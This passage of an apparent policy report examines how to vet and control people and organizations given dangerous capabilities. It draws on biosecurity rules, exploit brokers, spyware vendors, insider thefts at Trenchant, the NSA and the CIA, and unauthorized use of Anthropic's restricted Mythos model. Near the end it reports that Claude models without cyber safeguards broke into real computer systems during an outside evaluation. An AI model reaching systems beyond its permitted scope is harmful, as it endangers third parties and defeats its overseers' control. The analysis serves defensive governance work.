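The harm done by the 500 false alarms also depends on the response to them. Dismissing 500 people would ruin a field of research, but a manager could talk privately with each of them without much damage. The nuclear program's power to suspend people without accusing them of anything is therefore more useful than a slightly better test.

### What laboratories must do for Tier 1 agents

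The government chose a middle course between the nuclear program's approach and the board's advice. Executive Order 13546, the 2010 order behind Tier 1, divided the select agent list much as the board had suggested. It also directed a panel of federal experts to advise on how to ensure that people with access to the top tier were reliable. The resulting rule, Justia (2012), introduced suitability assessments for people with access to Tier 1 agents, while researchers who work only with other select agents need just the FBI's check.

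Each institution designs its own procedures, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2012) is meant to help it develop a program that suits its site. Before granting access, an institution can review criminal, work and education records, many of which it already holds from hiring. Afterwards, the Federal Select Agent Program explains, it must give staff ways to report concerns about themselves and each other. Officials have several kinds of insider in mind, including people who are coerced and people who change after a major life event.

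The select agent rules are less strict than the military's on medical matters. They do not specifically require institutions to monitor medication or illness, although institutions must run an occupational health program for Tier 1 staff. Officials also encourage a voluntary "opt out", described by the Federal Select Agent Program, that lets people give up access temporarily during an illness or a long absence. Institutions do not have to report this to the government. People can step back before anyone has to judge their reliability, which removes some of the penalty for honesty that weakens the nuclear program.

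Letting institutions design their own programs keeps the burden low, but a weak institution can design a weak one. The Ivins case is a warning because, on paper, the Army's rules let supervisors do nearly everything they needed to.

A more recent case at Fort Detrick tested the Tier 1 rules. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services halted work at the Integrated Research Facility, a National Institutes of Health laboratory that studies Ebola and other lethal viruses. Fox News reported, citing an unnamed official, that a researcher there had poked holes in a coworker's protective equipment after a romantic quarrel. Officials placed the facility's director on leave, reportedly for not passing on word of the incident.

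That account gives few details, and they may be wrong. If it is broadly right, someone used a containment laboratory to attack one person without removing any vials, so an inventory would not have shown anything missing. Ebola is a Tier 1 agent, so the institution already had to assess the suitability of staff who worked with it. No background check could have predicted the quarrel, and quarrels between partners are so common that they predict almost nothing. But the people nearby may well have known about this one. The reported failure to pass the news upward is more troubling, because the Tier 1 system depends on reports reaching someone who can act.

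### What colleagues can see

The National Research Council's 2009 committee considered observation more promising than testing. Studies of attacks, espionage and workplace violence suggest that most perpetrators move gradually from idea to act and show signs along the way that colleagues can be trained to recognize. The committee therefore recommended training, better management and trusted ways to report concerns.

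That research mostly studies people who did something terrible and looks for earlier warning signs. It provides much less evidence on how many people show the same signs and harm nobody. In the terms of the table above, it estimates the detection rate but not the false alarm rate, which matters more.

The anthrax investigation shows both kinds of result. In 2002 the FBI was looking closely at Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army institute, whom numerous people had reported as suspicious. He had previously had access to the right strain of anthrax, knew how someone might spread it by mail and had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used to treat it. But he had been prescribed the antibiotic for a persistent infection, and the FBI later established that he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. The government paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million.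 The bureau received the tip about Ivins in the same period and had no good way to tell which report mattered. It eventually investigated 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth.

Observation is most useful when the sign is specific. On July 9, 2008, Ivins told a therapy group about a plan to kill coworkers, a bulletproof vest and a way to get a gun. Innocent people almost never say such things, so a statement like that is far stronger evidence than any questionnaire. The next morning a counselor, not a colleague or supervisor, called the police, who took Ivins to a hospital. The panel believed that this prevented a mass shooting. Two weeks later the hospital, having found no danger to anyone, released Ivins over the counselor's objections.

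It is easier to require people to report concerns about colleagues than to get them to do it. Two experienced ombuds, who handle complaints in confidence, told the committee that people first consider what their supervisor is like, how others who complained have fared and how much power they have. The committee thought that imposing a duty to report after a scandal could backfire if staff saw it as punishment. It also noted that scientists are usually put in charge of laboratories because of their research, often with no training in managing people. Airline unions deal with part of the problem by running their own reporting systems for pilots and flight attendants, so a worried colleague doesn't have to go to the boss first.

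### What an AI developer gets from a customer's background checks

Anthropic has only the applicant's attestation that Red Team users had background checks, which doesn't show how thorough a check was or what it found. At best, the employer ran a check like the FBI's with far fewer databases. Anthropic gets none of the continuing observation, because a background check covers only the past. Peter Williams, the executive who sold a US defense contractor's exploits to a Russian broker, must have passed such checks to reach his position.

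Some customers, such as banks and government red teams, probably watch their staff. Anthropic benefits from this but cannot tell which customers do it. A manager who is worried about an employee must also remember that the employee has access to the model, and then act on it. The cap of 75 users helps, because an administrator can know everyone on a list that short, which would be impossible in a large company with thousands of seats.

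In other firms, coworkers may have little to observe. Ivins's colleagues saw him weep openly at his desk, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, but coworkers who meet only on video calls would probably miss such behavior. At the five-person firm described earlier, the owners would have to report themselves. Individuals with Defense Access may have no employer.

Insider misconduct may also be more common in computing than in biology. Schouten cited a Carnegie Mellon finding that insiders carried out about 43% of data breaches. That figure is a share of breaches, not of employees, so it can't be used as a base rate in the table above. But if it reflects a higher rate of misconduct, checks on people would work better for cyber-capable models than for anthrax.

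Developers have one advantage over laboratories: they can observe the work itself. If 10,000 users each run ten sessions a day, and automated monitoring wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day. Screening also produces false alarms, but a manager who receives a bad polygraph or mood test result learns nothing more by looking at it longer, whereas a reviewer can open a flagged session and read what the user asked for. This review works only where the developer, or someone it trusts, can see the records, so customers with retention exemptions weaken it. It also reveals misuse only after the misuse has started.

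A developer could copy the less burdensome parts of the Tier 1 system without asking for anyone's medical history. It could require each organization to name a person who will remove a user's access when in doubt and report removals for misconduct to the developer. It could also let users pause their own access without giving a reason. A pathogen laboratory must already tell the government when it ends someone's access, and why. The attestations Anthropic requires for Red Team Access include nothing comparable. The duties proposed here would take a small firm an hour or two a year. Polygraphs and psychological tests would be far more burdensome, identify almost no unreliable users and give honest defenders another reason to download an open model instead.

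None of these duties helps with an individual who works alone, because nobody is there to notice a change. The developer can only check that person's identity at the start and review their usage logs afterwards, which is a good reason to keep exploit development out of the tier that admits such people.

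## Judging an organization and its purpose

A bank that watches every employee closely can still be a bad license holder if the bank itself intends harm or passes the capability to someone who does. Exploit brokers have had to judge whole organizations for more than 20 years, and they have become fairly good at checking exploits but not customers.

### Why neither side can check the other

According to Charlie Miller's *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), the basic difficulty is that a seller has to prove that an exploit works, and any proof may give it away. If the seller attacks the buyer's computer, the buyer can record the attack, but if the seller attacks their own computer, the buyer can't tell whether the seller has rigged it. Even a description may reveal too much, because a buyer who hears that a flaw affects every version since 3.21a can compare that version with the previous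 one and search only the code that changed.

Miller's best workaround was for the buyer and seller to meet in person. The buyer installs the software from their own discs on the seller's computer, and the seller attacks it over a direct cable and then takes the computer home. This is slow and expensive, and a skilled seller could still tamper with the hardware. No demonstration protects the buyer after the sale, because a seller who has sold exclusive rights still remembers the flaw and can sell it again or report it to the software's maker under another name.

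Miller, a five-year veteran of the National Security Agency, tried to sell two exploits. In 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program, and a friend's company offered it to US agencies for a 10% cut. One agency agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Miller handed it over before he was paid. After two weeks without an answer he grew nervous and published a hash, a short code computed from the exploit that would let him prove he had it first. He settled for $50,000. The other exploit, for PowerPoint, belonged to an acquaintance. The buyer wanted to speak to people both sides knew, and Microsoft patched the flaw before the deal closed.

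In both cases, personal contacts replaced vetting. Time pressure also discouraged vetting, because a patch could make the exploit worthless while the seller was still investigating the buyer. AI developers don't have this excuse, since a model loses little value while they review an application.

The trade has since dealt with most of the problems that concern money. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010) describes a process in which the researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement, shows identification and fills in a form. Netragard agrees a price with its buyer, tests the exploit and pays in three monthly installments. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) reports similar terms in the leaked e-mails of an Italian spyware company. Buyers had a few days or weeks to test an exploit, and payments stopped if the software's maker patched the flaw. One Russian freelancer replaced an exploit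 free of charge when a patch disabled it within a month. Prices are also better known, and Trend Micro compiled them in early 2026 from lists that several buyers had published.

These arrangements protect the two parties from each other, but do nothing for the people the exploit may be used against. Netragard takes about ten steps to check the researcher's identity and the code, and promises in its rules to keep the names of buyers and researchers secret. So a researcher who cares where an exploit ends up has to trust the broker's judgment, which outsiders cannot check.

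### What brokers say about their customers

Exploit brokers' public rules on buyers are short. In 2010 Netragard sold only to US-based clients with a "unique and justifiable need". Zerodium, an American broker that closed in 2025, offered its exploits to "a very limited number of eligible government institutions" and used no resellers. Crowdfense, a large buyer in the United Arab Emirates, wants exploits that let government agencies lawfully extract information from specific targets, according to Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers*. Its platform combines advance vetting with anonymity for those who want it.

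Whether hacking is lawful depends on whose law applies. A government that has made criticism a crime can lawfully hack its critics, and a rule that admits all governments would also admit that one.

Operation Zero, the Russian broker that the United States sanctioned in February, has the clearest customer rule of all. It says it will sell only to non-NATO countries, The Stack reports, and according to The Record it also explicitly marketed its tools to foreign intelligence agencies. The US Treasury says the broker's customers used the exploits in ransomware attacks, and SecurityWeek reports that the broker's owner set up a company in the Emirates to get around US sanctions on Russian banks. These findings come from a hostile government rather than a court. But the broker's own advertising is enough to show that a customer rule can be clear, public and easy to apply without making anyone safer,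 because this one sorts buyers by country and not by what they will do with the exploits.

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold governments software that took over phones and computers. In its published customer policy, the company promised not to sell to governments on international blacklists and to review buyers for human rights concerns. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal e-mails, which allowed outsiders to compare its sales with the policy. The records included a 480,000-euro invoice to Sudan's intelligence service. A UN arms embargo applied to the conflict in Darfur at the time of the sale.

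The Ethiopian case shows how a company's review of a customer can fail. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had reported that someone was using Hacking Team's software against Ethiopian journalists abroad. In a reply to Human Rights Watch, Hacking Team (2015) said it had first questioned its customer, the Ethiopian security agency. The agency answered that the target was not a journalist but an opponent of the government who it had reason to believe posed a threat of violence. Hacking Team's inquiry was inconclusive. The company suspended support, which some of its staff favored simply because they thought the Ethiopian investigators were inept. It kept the contract because it could not demonstrate a violation.

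A contract like that is nearly useless as a safeguard, because the seller has to prove misuse while the buyer holds the evidence and decides who counts as a threat. Human Rights Watch (2015) gives a harsher account. Using the leaked e-mails, it found that the company kept training Ethiopian agents and negotiated further contracts despite repeated reports of abuse. The two accounts differ about how much the company cared, but in both it kept the customer.

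Hacking Team's own suppliers did no better. Netragard's program was meant for US buyers only, yet Tsyrklevich found that Hacking Team bought through an American proxy company, with Netragard's knowledge and consent. In March 2015 Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, wrote to Hacking Team, "We do understand who your customers are both afar and in the US". After the leak, he said in eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* that Netragard had not known the full extent of those dealings and could not rely on its contracts. Netragard shut the program down, and in *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* it gave as one reason that it "could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers". It later restarted the program.

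That explanation is too generous. Citizen Lab published evidence of Hacking Team's software on an Emirati activist's computer in 2012, a year before Netragard began working with the company, and in early 2014 it named 21 governments it suspected of being customers. An hour of reading would have given Netragard reason to question the sale. It could have refused without access to Hacking Team's secrets if it had a rule that credible public reports of abuse count against a buyer until the buyer answers them.

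Bad publicity alone had little effect on Hacking Team. Tsyrklevich found that the reports raised the company's profile and even brought it business, and that its exploit suppliers stayed. Other companies' refusals to sell also helped it. In 2013 an Israeli reseller approached Hacking Team about a customer because the political commitments of NSO Group, a competitor, prevented the reseller from selling that customer NSO's spyware. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export permission, and the company then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union.

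### NSO Group's customer review

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, has described its vetting in more detail than most of its rivals. In June 2021 it reported that it sold only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that it reviewed each prospective customer's human rights record. It said these reviews had led it to turn down more than $300 million in business, and that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse.

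Less than three weeks later, Amnesty International and a group of news organizations reported finding traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. The findings show that some customers who passed the review misused the software, but not how often, because Amnesty tested people it had reason to think were targets rather than a random sample. The $300 million shows that the review sometimes cost NSO money, but a company can reject many bad customers and still accept several others.

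In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List after finding that foreign governments had used NSO's tools to target officials, journalists, activists and others. American companies need a license to supply NSO, and the department normally refuses it.

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users' devices. A federal judge held NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which may cost NSO more than the original damages would have.

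NSO had long maintained that its customers operated Pegasus and that it could not see whom they targeted. According to filings in the lawsuit, the customer entered a phone number and NSO's technology did nearly everything else. The filings also said that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse. A seller that provides a continuing service can do this, unlike a broker who has already delivered a file. But outsiders, including Citizen Lab, Amnesty and WhatsApp's own engineers, discovered much of the known misuse. A developer that hosts an AI model is better able to detect misuse than NSO claimed to be, because it can read the requests, at least for customers whose records it keeps.

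### Rules for governments that buy and sell

After the Pegasus reports, Israel tightened the declaration that foreign agencies sign when they buy such systems. It now defines terrorism and serious crime, and states that expressing an opinion or criticizing the state does not by itself count as either. This removes the ambiguity that Ethiopia exploited in its answer to Hacking Team, but it does not stop an agency from lying when it signs.

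Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments endorsed. They promised, among other things, to oversee their own use of such tools and to favor responsible sellers when buying them. The code is voluntary, and Israel, home to several leading sellers, did not endorse it.

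The United States has gone further by using its power as a customer. A 2023 executive order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to repress people. Agencies therefore have to look at a vendor's other customers, which Netragard failed to do. Since 2024 the State Department has also been able to refuse visas to people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and it soon applied the policy to 13 people.

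In September 2024 the US immigration enforcement agency signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli spyware company that presented itself as an ethical alternative to NSO. Within weeks the White House paused the contract to review it under the order's procurement rule. In January 2025 WhatsApp reported that someone had used Paragon's software against about 90 people, including journalists, and Paragon then ended its dealings with Italy, one of its customers. The next administration lifted the pause in August 2025 under the same rule, so the rule's effect depended on who was enforcing it.

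### Private companies hacking for the US government

The US government is also setting up a program that will let private companies carry out attacks on its behalf. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 12, 2026) allows vetted US companies to break into the systems of foreign criminal groups, either to collect information secretly or to disrupt and destroy. The companies work under contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and an official from each department runs the program. The two officials cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

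The memorandum lists what officials must consider when they choose companies, but lets them set the standards. The list includes technical skill, "proven performance of cyber operations", secure premises, vetting of staff, and reliability. Officials may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract, and they must reassess each company at least once a year. The criteria are also supposed to let in small firms, but many would struggle to post a bond of that size, and few companies can lawfully have performed such operations except as government contractors. The program may therefore choose mostly from firms the government already knows.

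The program's best feature is that it approves each operation separately from the company. Its directors must review a written plan for every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. If a company finds that it has hit an American's system by mistake, it must immediately stop and report the mistake. None of the brokers or AI developers described so far lists a check of each individual target.

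The definition of a target is looser. It covers any foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) reads this as a ban on attacking state-associated groups, but the text is narrower and would still permit attacking a ransomware gang that a foreign intelligence service protects or sometimes gives work to. CSIS is right that sorting criminals from state hackers can take months of intelligence work, but the memorandum treats doubtful cases as permitted targets.

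The program's operating procedures were due by October 11, 60 days after the memorandum. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still choosing leaders and had not settled how it would pay companies or protect them. CSIS notes that companies worry about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorized access to computers a crime, and about cartels retaliating against their staff.

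Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents, and proposes that officials first test any agent on simulated networks, keep tamper-proof logs and ensure operators can shut it down. The program would also put AI developers in an awkward position. OpenAI, for example, forbids testing systems without the owner's permission, which would exclude a gang's server. A developer with such a rule would have to refuse the work or accept the government's approval in place of the owner's. Some of the program's rules are in a classified annex.

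### Real, competent, authorized

Vetting an organization involves three separate questions: whether it is the business it claims to be, whether it can do the work competently, and whether the target's owner has agreed to this particular task. Ethiopia's security agency was real, whatever Hacking Team's staff thought of its competence, but the people it spied on had not agreed. Licensors often treat a good answer to one question as a partial answer to the others.

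A technically skilled organization can have a criminal purpose. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the criminal group FIN7 had set up a front company, Combi Security, which posed as a penetration-testing firm to recruit hackers. The company's website listed several of the group's victims as clients. AI developers ask small testing firms for some evidence of this kind, such as a website describing their services. Combi's hackers were competent, so a developer that checked only skill and public presence might have licensed the company, although a phone call to one of its supposed clients would have exposed it.

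| Evidence | Is the organization real? | Is it competent? | Has the target's owner agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business registration | On paper | No | No |
| Professional accreditation | Yes | Largely, when last assessed | No |
| Credit for a past vulnerability | Weak evidence | One person found one flaw | No |
| Signed letter of authorization | Weak evidence | No | Only if someone checks who signed |
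| Code that the owner places on the system | No | No | Usually, for that system |

**Accreditation** is the strongest of these as evidence of competence. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits testing firms, examines a firm's methods and policies as well as its staff's qualifications, and firms that break its code of conduct can lose membership. The British government's CHECK scheme also requires testers to hold a security clearance, so it provides some evidence about the people too. Neither scheme is perfect. In 2020 someone posted online what appeared to be internal notes from NCC Group, a large testing firm, on CREST's exams, and CREST opened an investigation.

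Skill at attacking systems also does not guarantee the ability to keep a dangerous tool under control. An opinion piece in TechRadar argues that admission to a restricted AI program does not show that an organization's access is safe, because contractors, support staff and outside partners may also be able to reach the system. It suggests that a company name one person who can cut off access without convening a committee. An accreditor could check for such a person in a few minutes, and having one would be a better sign of readiness than another certificate.

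**Credit for a past vulnerability** shows that someone once found a flaw and reported it, but it is very weak evidence of what that person will do with the next one. Vitaliy Toropov, the Russian freelancer who gave Hacking Team a free replacement, had reported dozens of flaws through two legitimate programs since 2011. His reports fell off sharply in late 2013, around the time he began selling to Hacking Team. Any licensor counting credits that autumn would have rated him highly. A long record of responsible reporting is still worth something, since it takes time and often money to build.

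Written authorization is the only one of the usual documents that addresses whether the target's owner has consented. It can be forged, and a genuine letter can come from the wrong party. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire who had entered a county courthouse at night. They carried a letter from the state's court administration, which had hired the firm to test its security, but the county owned the building and nobody had told the sheriff. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later. The same confusion can easily arise online, where a client may own a website but rent the server it runs on from a company that has not agreed to the test.

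A licensor who wants to rely on such letters has to contact the signer through an address or phone number it finds independently and ask what the signer owns. This is too slow to do for every test. The licensor can automatically check for a code placed on the target system, but the code shows control of the system, not ownership, and an attacker who has already broken in could also place it. The check would still stop a user from simply entering a stranger's address.

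Consent matters when the model is about to act against a live system outside the user's own network. A developer could require the code or a confirmed letter only then. Most of what approved users do is ordinary defensive work, such as analyzing malware or attacking a copy of a program on their own machine, and would not be affected.

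## Keeping approved people from passing the capability on

Trenchant builds exploits for the United States and its closest allies, and it would have passed any check of whether an organization was real, competent and authorized. Between 2022 and 2025, one of its senior executives sold its exploits to a Russian broker. Vetting reduces the chance of such a betrayal, but the capability's owner also needs controls that work when vetting fails.

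Four ordinary controls matter most. An inventory lets the owner see what exists and who holds it. Separation of duties prevents any one person from both taking something and hiding the theft. Logging records who opened or copied what. Independent investigation keeps suspects away from inquiries into their own conduct.

### The sale of Trenchant's exploits

Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In 2016 he joined a company that became part of Trenchant, the exploit-building arm of the US defense contractor L3Harris. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reconstructs the case largely from court papers. In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous e-mail account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a broker that advertises its sales to non-NATO countries. They agreed on $240,000 for a first exploit component, with further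 payments once the broker had confirmed that it worked. Williams would earn more if he supplied an update after a patch. Prosecutors say he chose this buyer because it paid the most.

He sold seven more components over the next three years. His contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and included regular payments for support after each sale, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He collected about $1.3 million, while Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million in the same period.

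In October 2024 Trenchant made Williams its general manager. That month the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry, and Williams supervised the person who ran it.

Early in 2025 Williams told one of Trenchant's developers on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later fired him. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser, but he told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, points out that Williams, who had stolen the exploits himself, was in charge of the leak inquiry and fired the wrong man.

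Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth component. He sent the code days before he met FBI agents. On July 2 he told them that the most plausible way for an insider to take code from the company's secure network, which had no internet connection, was to carry it out on a portable device. He later admitted that he had done this himself. On August 6 agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

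Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and on February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, Zero Day reports. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. According to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*, prosecutors did not accuse either company of wrongdoing.

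### What the sanctions could and could not reach

On the day of the sentence, the US government sanctioned the buyer. MeriTalk reports that the sanctions covered Operation Zero, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and entities. The title of the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) refers to the theft and sale of government cyber tools. Lis and colleagues note that the sanctions were also the first use of a US law against the theft of American intellectual property.

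Sanctions freeze the targets' assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. That may discourage some researchers from selling to the broker, but it doesn't recover the code. Williams kept selling even after he discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians.

Some of Trenchant's work may have spread further. During 2025 Google found an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna in the hands of three groups. Google first saw it in February, when a surveillance company's customer used it, and again in July, when a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Chinese criminals then used it in broad campaigns to steal money. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports.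 Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) repeats the theory that it got out through Williams's sales, but prosecutors have never said which products he sold, so this remains a guess. Most of the flaws in the kit were years old and already patched, but exploits can stay useful for years against people who don't update their phones.

Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, which Trenchant could have sold to any customer without the government's permission. The Justice Department says they were meant only for the US government and select allies. Both may be true, in which case the only barrier to selling them to a Russian buyer was the policy of the company Williams ran.

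### Which controls Trenchant lacked

Trenchant had logs, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity and data on the secure network, including the hacking tools. He could copy the exploits, read the records that might have exposed him, and supervise the search for the culprit. Trenchant's main failure was not separating these duties, and its second was not making the investigation independent. An inventory would not have helped much, because copying an exploit leaves the original in place.

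Unlike the company's inquiry, the FBI's did not report to Williams, and it identified him. He was still advising the agents a month before he confessed, but he could not choose whom they investigated. The fired developer lost the job because the company's inquiry lacked that independence. A company that loses something dangerous should hand the inquiry to someone who never had access to what was lost, which in a small firm probably means an outsider.

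Uren expects governments to push contractors toward stronger personnel security, and this case gives some support for that. Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since 2020, and his wife said she had urged him to cut back. A program like the one for nuclear weapons might have led him to step aside. But exhausted executives are common, and very few sell secrets to Russia. His spending, which included a Porsche, a Tesla and more than $700,000 on vacations, would not have stood out much either, because he earned more than $775,000 in 2024 alone. Taking away his super-user access would have been easier and more reliable than assessing his mood, since a general manager seldom needs to copy the company's exploits.

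### Losses at the NSA and the CIA

Intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools on a larger scale. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to sell tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), and over the following months it published many of them. One was EternalBlue, which exploited a Windows flaw the NSA had kept secret. Criminals and spies soon built it into attacks such as WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017.

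Nobody has established publicly how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators suspected an NSA operator of leaving them on an outside computer. More than a year later, officials still didn't know whether a hacker or an insider was responsible, according to *The New York Times*. With a complete inventory and good logs, the NSA could at least have narrowed down who had held that set of files.

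Tools can also leak without any betrayal, because each use of an exploit gives the target a chance to copy it. Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of the same tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. It suggested that the group had captured them when the NSA used them in an attack.

The search for the Shadow Brokers' source led the FBI to Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked for the NSA and other agencies. In August 2016 agents found about 50 terabytes of government data at his home, which he had collected over some two decades. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information and received a nine-year prison sentence in 2019. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving the data to anyone and never publicly tied him to the Shadow Brokers.

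The main problems in Martin's case were missing inventory and weak control over what people carried out of the building. Checks on his loyalty would have found little, since he seems to have been a hoarder, not a spy. The loss was no less dangerous, because a burglar could have taken from his house a collection that the NSA guarded with armed police. The agency had promised tighter control of its most privileged users after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, but the Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the NSA had not effectively reduced their number or fully put in place the technology to monitor them.

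The thief at the CIA had a grievance that his managers knew about. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who built hacking tools, fell out with a colleague and then with his superiors, who reprimanded him in April 2016 for restoring project access that they had removed. Later that month, according to prosecutors, he used administrator access that he still held to copy the tools and then deleted logs. He left the agency in November, and WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. A first jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for offenses that also included possessing child sexual abuse images.

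In October 2017, a CIA task force reviewing the theft found that the agency's hacking unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. Staff shared administrator passwords, nothing effectively controlled removable drives, and "historical data was available to users indefinitely". The system also lacked user activity monitoring and a robust audit record, so the CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not know.

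The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is almost 200 times the lower one because investigators could learn so little from the logs. As with Ivins, the warning signs reached people with the power to act, but they acted only on the project that Schulte was quarreling over and left him with a way into everything else.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

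Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as a model too dangerous to release generally. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum began using it. They had used it regularly since then and still had access when Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this on April 21.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, says that this person's legitimate access helped make the group's use possible. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

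At least three controls failed. The contractor had more access than the work required. The vendor's environment apparently did not check whether each person using the model was on an approved list. And if monitoring detected the two weeks of unauthorized use, nobody acted in time to stop it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance, because the group used a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's. But Anthropic chose the vendor and decided what it could access.

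The group seems to have done no harm. It spent its time "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*. Monitoring for misuse might have missed the group because requests for websites don't look like attacks. A developer needs a separate check that the people using a restricted model are the people it approved.

VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic was better placed to answer the last question than Trenchant would have been, if the vendor's environment logged the requests.

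David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The arithmetic supports him. If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 95% among 3,000 people, but about 7% among 75, the cap for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A cap therefore greatly reduces the risk for each license holder. It helps the developer less, because 200 organizations with 75 users each add up to 15,000 people.

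Lindner added that if a random forum got in, China already had too. The incident shows that a capable state could probably have done the same, but it doesn't show that one did.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models running without cyber safeguards had broken into real computer systems on three occasions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment. No employee passed the capability on, but a license based on who may use a model offers little protection if the model can reach strangers' computers during a test.

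### An alleged insider and an intrusion in October

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that someone had installed it about two days earlier, and that cameras several times showed an engineer, employed since July 2025, near the room, which the engineer had no authority to use. Police arrested the engineer on October 9, and OpenAI fired the engineer the same day.

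The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer had contacts with the Saudi royal family and planned to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). The defense says the Saudi military official who rebooked flights for the engineer's family is a relative. In November prosecutors also alleged that the engineer had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). None of these claims has been tested in court.

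TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. If the allegations are true, separating access partly worked, because an engineer who wanted the executives' secrets had to bug a room to get them. The device was also found quickly, within two days. The alleged uploads are more worrying, because a company should be able to detect its files being sent to a private storage account. The material at risk also differed from an exploit, because a conversation about how to train a better model can help a rival build one without copying any files.

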